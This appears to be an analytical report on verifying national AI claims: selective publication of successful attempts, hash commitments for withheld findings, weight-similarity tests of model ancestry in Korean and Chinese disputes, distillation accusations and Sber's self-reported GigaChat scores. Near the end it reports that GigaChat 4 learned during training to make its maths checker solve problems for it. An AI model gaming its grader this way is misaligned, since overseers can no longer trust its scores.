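A year later, AI got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time, according to La Nación's *La IA obtuvo por primera vez la máxima calificación* (2026). البلاد's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. To compare these scores with those from 2025, a reader needs to know who graded them and whether the companies published their proofs. The number of newspapers that carried the story doesn't corroborate the scores, because several may have relied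 on the same report from the news agency AFP, which Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) credits for its version.

Perfect scores also make the olympiad less useful for comparing countries. If American and Chinese models both get 42 points, the contest can't show which is better.

### What one success doesn't show

Suppose Southland's model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 300 tries is

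$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

Southland can publish the success and leave out the failures, which would number about 297 on average. Outsiders who see only the solution can't tell this model from one that succeeds every time. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000 tries for the same 95% chance of at least one success. At $20 a try, that would cost about $60,000, which a government could easily afford.

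The failures matter less when the developer can easily recognize a success. If a program can test each attempt, a low success rate mostly means a larger bill, but if an expert has to read every answer, getting through 297 wrong ones could take months. In Green's experience, models are better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

Setting the problems in advance makes lucky successes much less likely, but only if the developer can't make many private attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt has less than one chance in a billion of solving five or more out of six if it gets one attempt at each. If its developer privately makes 300 attempts at each problem and can recognize a correct answer, the chance rises to 97%. The olympiad's graders would see the same six solutions from this model as from a much better one.

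Costs can mislead in the same way. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. The researchers warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The $20,000 also covered the runs that found several dozen more flaws.

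Outsiders also have to rely on the developer's account of how much people helped the model. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all of the flaws they reported came from a single initial prompt with no human help afterward. For the July cryptography results, Anthropic published some of its prompts, and Green concluded from them that the staff had given the model little expert guidance. The published prompts are better evidence than an assurance alone, but Anthropic chose which ones to show.

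A result in one field is weak evidence about others, and as with self-reported scores, the developer chooses what to publish. Repeating an experiment and reporting every attempt is more informative. When Carlini and colleagues had models write attacks on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. This shows a large improvement at one task, but outsiders can't confirm the number of attempts.

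Companies may eventually be able to prove which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve, in which a company first commits to a model and later attaches a cryptographic proof that the model produced a given response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds of computing would need roughly 12 to 16 minutes. Such a proof would rule out the possibility that a person wrote the answer, but it wouldn't show how many other answers the company had discarded.

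### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had told it about discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

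The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the findings weaken the affected standards or break them completely. Those two outcomes would imply very different levels of model capability.

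That week, Anthropic had also published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that outside cryptographers, who could read those papers, judged the attack impractical. Their judgment doesn't apply to the withheld findings, which are unrelated to those papers.

The best outside evidence for the withheld findings came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that a discovery about algorithms in use was new and valid. The NCSC has the expertise to judge such a claim and would damage its reputation if the claim proved false. Its confirmation makes it unlikely that the companies invented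 the weakness or badly misunderstood their own results.

But Whitehouse confirmed less than the companies later announced. He wouldn't name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The public therefore relies on the companies, and on the NSA's remark about AI companies, for the claim that AI was involved. Whitehouse also spoke of a single discovery, so this doesn't establish that both companies found something, or that they did so separately. He didn't say publicly how many attempts the models needed or how much the companies' researchers helped.

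The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's remarks don't make clear whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves or accepted the NSA's assessment. Suppose each agency has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a claim. If they check it independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but if one repeats the other's conclusion, it is still 10%. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the British prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA, but the office presumably relied on the NCSC, so its agreement adds little evidence.

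### What the witnesses wanted

Everyone who vouched for the findings had some interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and wanted to impress investors without alarming governments. A serious but manageable discovery suits both aims. The companies also argued in their statement against slowing down cryptographic research. As rivals, each would normally have a reason to expose the other's exaggerations, but here they made the same claim together.

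The US government wanted organizations to replace old encryption quickly without causing a panic. Caputo and colleagues report that the government and the companies coordinated their statements and that the White House promoted the companies' statements. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the companies' cooperation with the government to America's commercial leadership. An American official's support is weaker evidence of an American achievement than a foreign rival's would be, though none of this makes the findings false.

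Britain has less to gain from praising American companies. But the NCSC had its own reason to stress the discovery. It wants organizations to meet its deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that the deadlines weren't optional. The NCSC also works closely with the NSA and might hesitate to contradict it in public.

The organizations' actions are also useful evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would be odd if they thought the weaknesses trivial. The NCSC kept its deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030, which fits Whitehouse's assurance that there was no immediate threat. The fall in Bitcoin's price that week is much weaker evidence, because most investors knew no more than the newspapers had reported.

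The companies could have proved more by breaking a challenge set by outsiders. But this would work only if the weakness is severe enough to exploit, and it would tell attackers which algorithm to study. A safer option is for the NCSC to create a secret test, have the companies solve it, and report the result without naming the algorithm. The NCSC would then no longer have to trust anyone else, though the public would still have to trust the NCSC.

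### Fixing the date with a hash

A developer that cannot yet publish a discovery can later prove that it already had the discovery. It describes the discovery in a file and runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With a good hash function such as SHA-3, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find a second file that gives the same string. The developer publishes only the string. When it releases the file, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published string.

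Carlini and colleagues published fifteen such hashes in April 2026, for software flaws and attacks they couldn't yet describe. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged that a hash doesn't reveal what is in a file, which could be empty. Until the release, outsiders know only that Anthropic has committed to some document.

Anthropic's dashboard now has a ledger of 7,349 hashes. Each is computed from a structured file with details such as the affected project, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The ledger shows a "date committed" for each hash, but Anthropic warns that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated the hash. Outsiders can verify that a hash existed only from the time someone outside Anthropic has a copy. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability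 disclosure dashboard*, recorded on a public mailing list that the dashboard counted 1,596 disclosed flaws on May 22. That record dates the total, but dating a particular hash requires a saved copy of that hash.

Someone could also cheat by committing to many guesses. If Southland publishes a thousand hashes of different predictions and later opens only the correct one, it will seem to have predicted the outcome. Outsiders can guard against this by counting the hashes that stay unopened. Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger and marks withdrawn ones. The security company VulnCheck argued that the real test would be whether Anthropic followed through as 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline.

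A very short file is unsafe because outsiders can guess its contents. If a company hashed only the name of a broken algorithm, anyone could hash the names of all the common algorithms and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

The joint statement of December 5 includes no hash. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each published one before comparing their findings, they could later have shown that they made their discoveries separately. A hash published now could still prove who had which method by December, even if the details stay secret for years.

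### How a government could prove a claim

Suppose Southland's government says its best unreleased model is the strongest in the world. It could enter the model in an officially graded contest, publish proofs in Lean, or report software flaws to foreign maintainers. These results would show that Southland had done something difficult, but not how often the model fails or whether people did part of the work.

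To support a claim about general ability, Southland would need to let outsiders choose a broad set of new problems and limit the time and the number of attempts. It would also have to publish every answer, including the wrong ones. A foreign inspector could watch the requests go in and confirm that no experts were helping. But this amounts to a test, and if Southland is willing to go that far, it might as well let a foreign institute run the model, as CAISI does with Chinese models whose weights are public.

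No government is known to have used any of these tools to prove a claim about its own country's model. The closest case is the NCSC's statement, in which one government vouched for a discovery another had shared with it. But the NCSC was warning about insecure encryption, and it didn't say the discovery showed that American AI was ahead. ByteDance's olympiad proofs were a company's achievement, even if newspapers treat such results as national ones.

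If a government offers no proof, outsiders can't conclude much from that, because the government may be hiding a strong model as easily as a weak one. For example, a security agency whose model finds software flaws may want to use them against other countries, which it couldn't do if it reported them and the maintainers fixed them.

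## How can outsiders tell whether a national model was built at home?

A country could pass a foreign inspector's tests with a model that another country's developers built. Suppose a company in the invented country of Southland downloads a strong Chinese model, trains it a little further on text in Southland's language and releases it under a new name. If the Chinese model scores 150 on an index, Southland's will score about 150 too, but Chinese developers did most of the work behind that score.

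Under the $6ND$ rule, training compute for two models of the same size is proportional to the number of tokens. If the Chinese developer used 15 trillion tokens and the Southland company added 1 billion, the company did one fifteen-thousandth as much computing as the developer. The company has shown that it can adapt a model, but not that it can assemble a huge body of text, keep thousands of chips running for weeks, or build a successor if Chinese developers stop publishing their weights. This difference matters to anyone asking what Southland could do alone, though a hospital that only wants a useful model can ignore it.

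### From a borrowed design to a borrowed model

No developer builds everything itself. Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's second vice science minister, told reporters in January 2026 that even the leading global companies use open-source technology such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Digital Today published his answers. What varies is how much a developer takes from others:

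| What the developer does | What it takes | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows a design | The number, size and arrangement of the layers | Train every weight, starting from random numbers |
| Borrows a component | The trained weights of one part, such as the part that processes images | Train the rest and connect the two |
| Distills | A stronger model's answers, as training data | Train its own weights on them |
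| Fine-tunes | A whole trained model | Train it further, for hours or for months |
| Rebadges | A finished model | Change the name |

A developer can combine these approaches, for example by training its own weights from random numbers and then improving them with a foreign model's answers.

Building on another developer's model isn't dishonest if the developer discloses it and follows the licence. Upstage built its December 2023 model, SOLAR-10.7B, on the French model Mistral-7B, which the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* page lists as the base. Disputes arise when a developer says it trained a model from scratch and outsiders suspect it didn't.

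### What each check needs

The paper *Who Built This Model?* (2026) sorts methods for tracing a model's ancestry by the access they require. Some need only the model's answers, some read its stored weights, and some run the model and observe its internal calculations. Other evidence comes from the files published with a model and from the developer's records.

| Evidence | Access needed | What it can show | What it misses |
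|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Published files | A shared design | Where the weights came from |
| Tokenizer | Published files | A borrowed vocabulary | A borrowed model with a new tokenizer |
| Weights | Both models' weights | A copy, fine-tuning or a borrowed component | Distillation |
| Logs and checkpoints | The developer's cooperation | Training that began from random numbers | The source of the training text, unless the developer shows that too |
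| Outputs | API access, for some methods with the probability of each token | A possible relationship | Often, which model influenced which |

Outsiders can quickly compare a model's configuration file and tokenizer with those of other models. The configuration file lists facts such as the number of layers, and the tokenizer is the vocabulary used to split text into tokens. A match proves little about the weights because many developers reuse published designs and vocabularies.

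Weights are much better evidence. Two models with the same design that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. One way to compare two models' weights is cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between the two lists of weights when each is pictured as an arrow. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a compressed copy of it, and 0.003 between Mistral-7B and an unrelated model of the same shape.

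One tool for identifying a model's parent samples 100 to 300 megabytes of the model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and matched none of 107 wrong pairings, but the test was small. The tool also failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to Mistral-7B because Upstage had expanded the model from 32 layers to 48. The lack of a match therefore doesn't prove that a developer started from scratch. A developer can also hide a model's origin by rearranging its weights without changing its answers. This prevents a direct comparison from finding the match, although some other measures still work.

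Bin Adil and Aamir consider it worse to falsely accuse a developer of copying than to miss a copy. Their tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, and it shows how similar unrelated models are on the same measure. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a similarity of 0.9 is unusually high.

Training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) can provide positive evidence that a developer did the work. A log records the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with random weights spreads its guesses roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so with 196,000 tokens its loss starts near

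$$\ln(196{,}000)\approx 12.2$$

A fine-tuned model already predicts text well, so its training loss would start far lower than that of a model trained from scratch, unless the developer had replaced its tokenizer. A dishonest developer could invent a training log, but months of matching checkpoints would be harder to fake. An inspector could resume training from one checkpoint on the recorded data and see whether the weights move toward the next checkpoint.

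If the suspect model is available only through an API, outsiders have to rely on its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how to extract a fingerprint from a base model and check whether the suspect still has it. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models that share no weights, using 250 runs of each, but its results are meant to suggest relationships for closer study.

### Naver's borrowed encoder

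South Korea's government had to decide how much borrowing to allow when it judged five teams in its project to build sovereign models, which it could present as the country's own. On January 15, 2026, the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing its originality standard. Digital Today reported that Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Sync used weights from the vision encoder of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the component that converts images and video into numbers the language model can process.

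The standard had technical, policy and ethical parts. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that a team had to train its model from scratch, even if it used open-source tools, and control the model without outside licensing restrictions. Ten outside specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, so they had much better evidence than the public did.

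In Naver's case, the specialists didn't need to compare weights. Ryu said that Naver's own technical report disclosed the borrowed weights, according to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He had no objection to an outside encoder as such, and Naver had no licensing problem. His objection was that Naver had used the weights frozen, meaning that it didn't update them in its own training. (Digital Today's report describes the weights as fine-tuned, but Ryu's answers in both accounts say that Naver used them as they were.)

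Naver later told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one made up only a small part of the model. The ministry didn't consider this explanation because it arrived too late. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to reapply.

Naver was eliminated under the originality rule, not for poor performance. It would probably have advanced otherwise, because the ministry had planned to keep four of the five teams and NC AI had already missed the benchmark threshold. Naver's model is probably one of the eight in the AI Index's corrected Korean count, which lists a HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B "Think". Digital Today's English version appears to have confused "think" with "sync", which are spelled almost identically in Korean.

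South Korea therefore gets credit in an international count for a model that its own government judged insufficiently independent. The two decisions don't conflict, because the AI Index credits the country of the organization that made the model, while the ministry wanted to know who had trained its parts. Neither decision measures how much of the model's ability came from Naver. The model doesn't use the borrowed image encoder to answer text-only questions, so a text-only score could still be good evidence of Naver's skill, but a score for understanding images would partly reflect Alibaba's.

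A pass-or-fail rule can't account for that difference. Ryu said that in the next round, the ministry planned to vary scores by how much of the training each team had done itself.

### A similarity that meant nothing

Two weeks before the ruling, Upstage, another team in the project, faced a more serious accusation. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, argued that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Z.ai. His main evidence, according to KoreaTechDesk, was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights.

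LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. Each such step has a list of multipliers, which usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training. That makes cosine similarity misleading. Take two unrelated lists, $a$ and $b$, whose entries average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the lists are unrelated, the average product of matching entries is $1\times1=1$. The average square of an entry is $1^2+0.1^2=1.01$. The cosine similarity is therefore about

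$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.01}\times\sqrt{1.01}}=\frac{1}{1.01}\approx 0.99$$

The two lists have nothing in common except that their entries are close to 1. If the entries had a standard deviation of 0.18, the lists' cosine similarity would be about 0.968, the same as Ko's figure. Cosine similarity works better in Bin Adil and Aamir's comparison because the entries of the large weight matrices they compare average close to zero, so unrelated matrices score near zero.

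A better test for LayerNorm is to subtract each list's average before computing cosine similarity, which gives the Pearson correlation. This measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places. The lists in these models have 4,096 entries, and at that length the correlation between unrelated lists would rarely fall outside the range from -0.03 to 0.03.

Sionic AI ran this test itself and published the results in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It also added two models for comparison. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft developed Phi independently. These are the results for the layer where each pair looked most alike:

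| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, Solar Open was no closer to GLM than Microsoft's model was. Layers in different positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, almost the same as the 0.95 for matching layers. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, the matching layers should have been clearly more similar. Sionic AI revised its conclusion but noted that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model comes from another. It recommended methods that examine more of the model.

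Upstage had already replied in public on January 2, a day after the accusation. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, and around 2,000 more watched online, Digital Today reported. He argued that LayerNorm made up only about 0.0004% of the model, which was a fair criticism of Ko's evidence. But he also claimed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko's analysis hadn't compared the rest of the model.

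Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open's has 196,000 entries and shares about 80,000 of them, or 41%, with GLM's. The overlap is 53% when measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000. Both figures are below the 70% that Kim gave as typical for tokenizers of the same family, so his argument doesn't depend on which vocabulary is used as the base. A separate tokenizer doesn't prove separate weights, though, since a developer can replace the tokenizer of a borrowed model.

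One complaint did lead to a correction. Upstage's software for running Solar Open used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Upstage updated the wording to cite the licence accurately. The borrowed code is not evidence either way about who trained the weights.

On January 15, the ministry let Upstage advance. Ryu said the evaluators had found no problem with the weights of any team except Naver, and treated the complaints about Upstage's references as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical failure. Because the specialists had access to training logs, their finding is better evidence than Upstage's own presentation. Together with Sionic AI's revised analysis, it leaves little reason to believe Upstage fine-tuned GLM.

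### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A similar dispute in China never reached a clear outcome. Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025. On July 4, a little-known group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) examined the attention layers, which determine how a model relates each token to the others. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these values form four curves for each model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927.

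Most other pairs of models in the paper had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The test also identified models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba made by upcycling. In upcycling, a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, usually by copying some of its layers to form the experts. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen, which would explain how a model with 72 billion parameters could resemble one with 14 billion.

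The evidence against Pangu deserves more weight than Ko's against Upstage because it included comparisons with other models. But unrelated models score well above zero on this test, so Pangu's 0.927 is less extreme than it looks. Correlations within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which the group considered natural variation even among models with shared training methods. If Alibaba trained the most similar of those models separately, a score close to Pangu's doesn't require copied weights. The comparison covered only twelve models, too few to show how often independent developers produce curves this similar.

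Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's. The group guessed that Huawei had replaced Qwen's tokenizer and reset the weights for tokens that didn't match. That is possible, but the paper gives no direct evidence.

Critics also pointed to Huawei's code. Zhang (2025) reports that it contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This shows that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but not that it reused Alibaba's model weights. Huawei acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

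Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the main accusation on July 5, saying it hadn't built the model by further training another company's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

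Bin Adil and Aamir observe that the dispute lacked a neutral party who could repeat the calculations. That party could compare individual weights in any matrices with the same shape, which would be more informative than comparing standard deviations. Huawei could also let outsiders inspect early checkpoints. Without either check, the similarity justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that Huawei copied Qwen.

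Whether Huawei started from Qwen matters less for China as a whole than for Huawei, because Qwen's developer is also Chinese. Even if Huawei did start from Qwen, it might still have done a great deal of training. Pangu's documentation gives a total of 13 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported for V3. If Huawei processed that much text on Ascend chips, the model is evidence that China can run a very large training job on domestic hardware, whoever trained the initial weights.

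### The distillation accusations

None of these weight comparisons can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The developer copies no weights, so the two models' weights needn't be similar.

A small amount of distillation, which means training on another model's answers, can make a large difference to a model's performance. In one experiment in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model scored 39.8% on a mathematics test before training on about 1,000 answers from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and 53.4% afterwards. A country whose developers depend on such answers may struggle to keep up if it loses access to the stronger model.

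OpenAI and Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling American models on a large scale early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. It accuses all six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in violation of their terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

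The agencies' claim is more plausible if "core" refers to the final stages of training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. It can't refer to the amount of text, because even 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3.

Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight months after V3, so it can't have helped to train the original V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release. It had enough time to fine-tune K3 on Fable 5's answers, but K3's main training run must have started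 before Fable 5 came out.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson defended distillation in general but didn't address what each company did. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026).

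Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in a model's behavior, but the evidence is usually ambiguous. A model that writes like Claude may have learned from Claude, from another model that learned from Claude, or from Claude's answers on public websites. Rawat and colleagues therefore compare the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. Let $\ell_R$ be the earlier model's average loss on a possible teacher's answers, and $\ell_S$ the suspect's loss on the same answers. The teacher's score is

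$$\ell_R-\ell_S$$

If the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.8 on teacher A's answers and from 1.1 to 1.0 on teacher B's, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.1, so A is more likely to be the teacher. The method requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each token of a given text, and an ordinary chat service doesn't provide them.

The method worked well when the researchers knew that the real teacher was among the candidates. It identified the teacher almost perfectly for 19 models they had trained themselves, and correctly for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But when they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, it got none of the seven right. This seriously limits the method's use for checking the American accusations, because companies with closed models often hide the full reasoning.

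Deciding whether any distillation took place was harder. A threshold was right in 85.5% of the controlled cases but only 53.6% of the cases with public models, where guessing would be right about half the time.

Results for well-known models can be difficult to interpret. For DeepSeek-R1, both OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, so the teacher, if there was one, could have been American or Chinese. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the top candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, which, taken literally, would mean an American company had distilled Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues consider that result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier model for comparison and the Chinese models may have learned from o1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work, but the paper doesn't treat the results as proof against DeepSeek.

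An American company's records are better evidence that someone collected its models' answers. They can show which accounts sent millions of similar requests, though linking those accounts to a Chinese developer may take further investigation. They don't show what the developer did with the answers. The agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list American models and the skills supposedly copied from them, but include no account records or sample requests for outsiders to check.

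A company can prepare better evidence in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes a way to choose a model's words so that another model trained on its answers picks up a detectable pattern. In the paper's tests, this had little effect on the quality of the answers. If the company published a hash of the pattern before releasing its model, outsiders could confirm that it hadn't searched for a convenient resemblance after the fact. A neutral institute could then test the Chinese model for the pattern without seeing either company's private records.

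## How well do these methods work on Russia's models?

Anyone can download GigaChat 4, Russia's largest AI model, but no independent evaluator had tested it two days after its release, Faisal (2026) reported on November 28 in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*. The model was developed by Sber, the country's largest bank, which is state-controlled. Because the weights are public, outsiders can judge the model by running it, without satellite images or trusted witnesses. Until they do, the main evidence is Sber's own scores and a few tests inside Russia.

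### What Sber claims

Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on July 6, 2026, free to users and open to developers, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). Sber said that in its internal tests the model came close to China's DeepSeek V3.2 on several measures. IT Brief UK noted that the announcement had no full table of results.

Sber's download page, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, has a table comparing the model with DeepSeek V3.2. GigaChat averages 60.1 over 15 tests, and DeepSeek averages 61.0. GigaChat averages about two points more than DeepSeek on the four tests that are clearly in Russian, and about two points less on the other eleven. It trails DeepSeek most on Terminal-Bench 2, where a model completes tasks by typing commands, scoring 13% against DeepSeek's 29%.

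Sber used the version of DeepSeek V3.2 that answers without reasoning first. Epoch AI's ECI of 146.6 for DeepSeek V3.2 is based on the reasoning version, so the near-tie doesn't mean GigaChat 3.5 Ultra would get a similar rating.

Sber also labels three of the scores "vs GPT-5". If these are win rates, GigaChat and DeepSeek both beat GPT-5 in 63% to 71% of comparisons, although Epoch rates GPT-5 three points above even the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. The human or AI judges may have rewarded style more than ability.

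CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) reported that GigaChat 4 came out on November 26 under the MIT licence. Sber compared the model with DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral Large 4, and said it had joined the leading group on a combined measure. All five are Chinese or French, so Sber did not claim here that GigaChat 4 matched an American model. Faisal points out that Sber also left out some of the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8.

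The first two rows below come from Sber's press release, carried in *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (Псковское агентство информации, 2026). The others come from Sber's technical report, as cited in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Faisal and Antipov, 2026). Sber reported all the scores itself.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue in Russian | 86 | Qwen 3.5: 82; GLM-5.3: 73 |
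| General tasks | 87 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 87; GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.5: 82 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.3% | DeepSeek 4.1: 61.8%; GLM-5.3: 71.7%; Mistral Large 4: 77.8% |
| HLE (exam questions) | 23.9% | DeepSeek 4.1: 43.4% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 35.4% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.3% |

The technical report gives weaker support than the press release for the claim to a place among the leaders. On DeepSWE, GigaChat 4 scored less than half as much as DeepSeek's smaller model.

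Sber also announced a combined score of 85 points for programming, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). GigaChat 4 got 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, but its average across that test, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE is 62.5%. The 85 must therefore depend on other tests, or on a different way of scoring these three.

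Sber's scores for its older model don't match either. In July it reported that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but in November it used 64.7% as the baseline for GigaChat 4. The new model improved by 38 points over the July score, but by only 16 over the November one. The older model's score on Terminal-Bench also rose, from 13.5% to 30.3%. GigaChat 3.5 had separate models for instant answers and for reasoning, so Sber may have tested the instant one in July and the reasoning one in November. It may also have changed the software that runs the tests.

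During training, GigaChat 4 learned to make the system checking its mathematics solve the problems instead. Sber's press release presents this as an achievement, but it is also a reason to want outside tests. It doesn't show that the model cheated on any benchmark, but an evaluator should read the model's transcripts as well as its scores.

### Could Sber have trained it?

GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. Antipov reports that Sber set a target of about 20 trillion training tokens, up from 11 trillion. The $6ND$ rule gives

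$$6\times(41\times10^{9})\times(20\times10^{12})\approx 4.9\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 7% of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 2,000 H100s could do the work in about three months.

There is little public evidence of how many chips Sber has. The GigaChat team listed 32 H100s when it submitted an earlier model to the Russian benchmark MERA, so it had access to the right kind of chip, but 32 of them would need almost 15 years to train GigaChat 4. The arithmetic shows only that a company with a few thousand H100s could have trained the model as Sber describes.

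### Looking for GigaChat and YandexGPT on the trackers

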